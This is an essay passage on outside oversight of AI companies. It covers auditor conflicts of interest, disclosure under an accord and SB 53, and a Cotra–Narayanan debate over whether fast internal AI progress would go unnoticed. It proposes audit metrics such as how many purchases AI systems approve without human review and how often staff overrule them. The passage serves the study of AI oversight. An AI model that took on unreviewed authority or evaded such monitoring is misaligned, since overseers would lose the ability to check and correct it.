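Financial auditing has long had this problem because companies pay the firms that check their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, and Enron collapsed the next year after hiding enormous debts. METR avoids fees for this reason, but even without one it felt pressure to stay on good terms with OpenAI. An auditor under the accord will probably feel more pressure than METR did.

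Outsiders may learn something even from an unpublished audit, because from January the public should know that all six companies have auditors. If five publish summaries of their audit findings and one does not, outsiders will have good reason to suspect the sixth.

### Would outsiders notice rapid progress?

Reports and audits also have to cover the right things. Cotra discussed this with Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who had argued against deferring to insiders, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025). They disagreed about whether AI could advance quickly inside companies without the rest of the world noticing.

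Cotra feared that companies would use AI almost entirely to speed up their own research, and put only enough work into products to keep investors interested. The public would judge AI by those products. By the time a company turned its best system to other work, that system might be far more capable than people had prepared for.

Narayanan thought this unlikely because AI would have to learn much of what it needed from real tasks in real organisations. Companies would have to release their systems to improve them, and the effects on society would be gradual whatever happened in the laboratory. He thought that if no early warning came, it would most likely be because people had not measured the right things. He also expected much outside safety research to continue as long as companies let outsiders use their models.

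Cotra then asked Narayanan what he would think if he could see the results of the companies' internal experiments on how much AI speeds up different jobs, along with logs and surveys of how staff use it. In her scenario, these showed employees rapidly handing over broad responsibilities, so that AI systems were leading teams, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views. He strongly supported requiring companies to disclose such information, which he considered a much lighter burden than restricting models that anyone can download.

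Cotra and Narayanan had not settled their disagreement, but they had agreed on private evidence that would help settle it. Cotra doubted that outsiders would get it. Some of it has since come out voluntarily, such as Anthropic's comparison of the hours worked by its AI agents and its employees. That comparison fits Cotra's fear better than Narayanan's expectation, but it measures how long the agents worked, not how much authority staff gave them. Anthropic also chose which figures to publish. By August 2026, the company was using a model internally that it had no plans to release, which outside researchers could not study in the way Narayanan had hoped.

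Most of the measures Cotra described would reveal little about how a company trains its models. Every three months, an auditor could count and publish how many purchases above a certain size an AI system approved without human review, or how often staff overruled its decisions. California's office could ask for these figures too, but SB 53 does not require companies to include them in their summaries.
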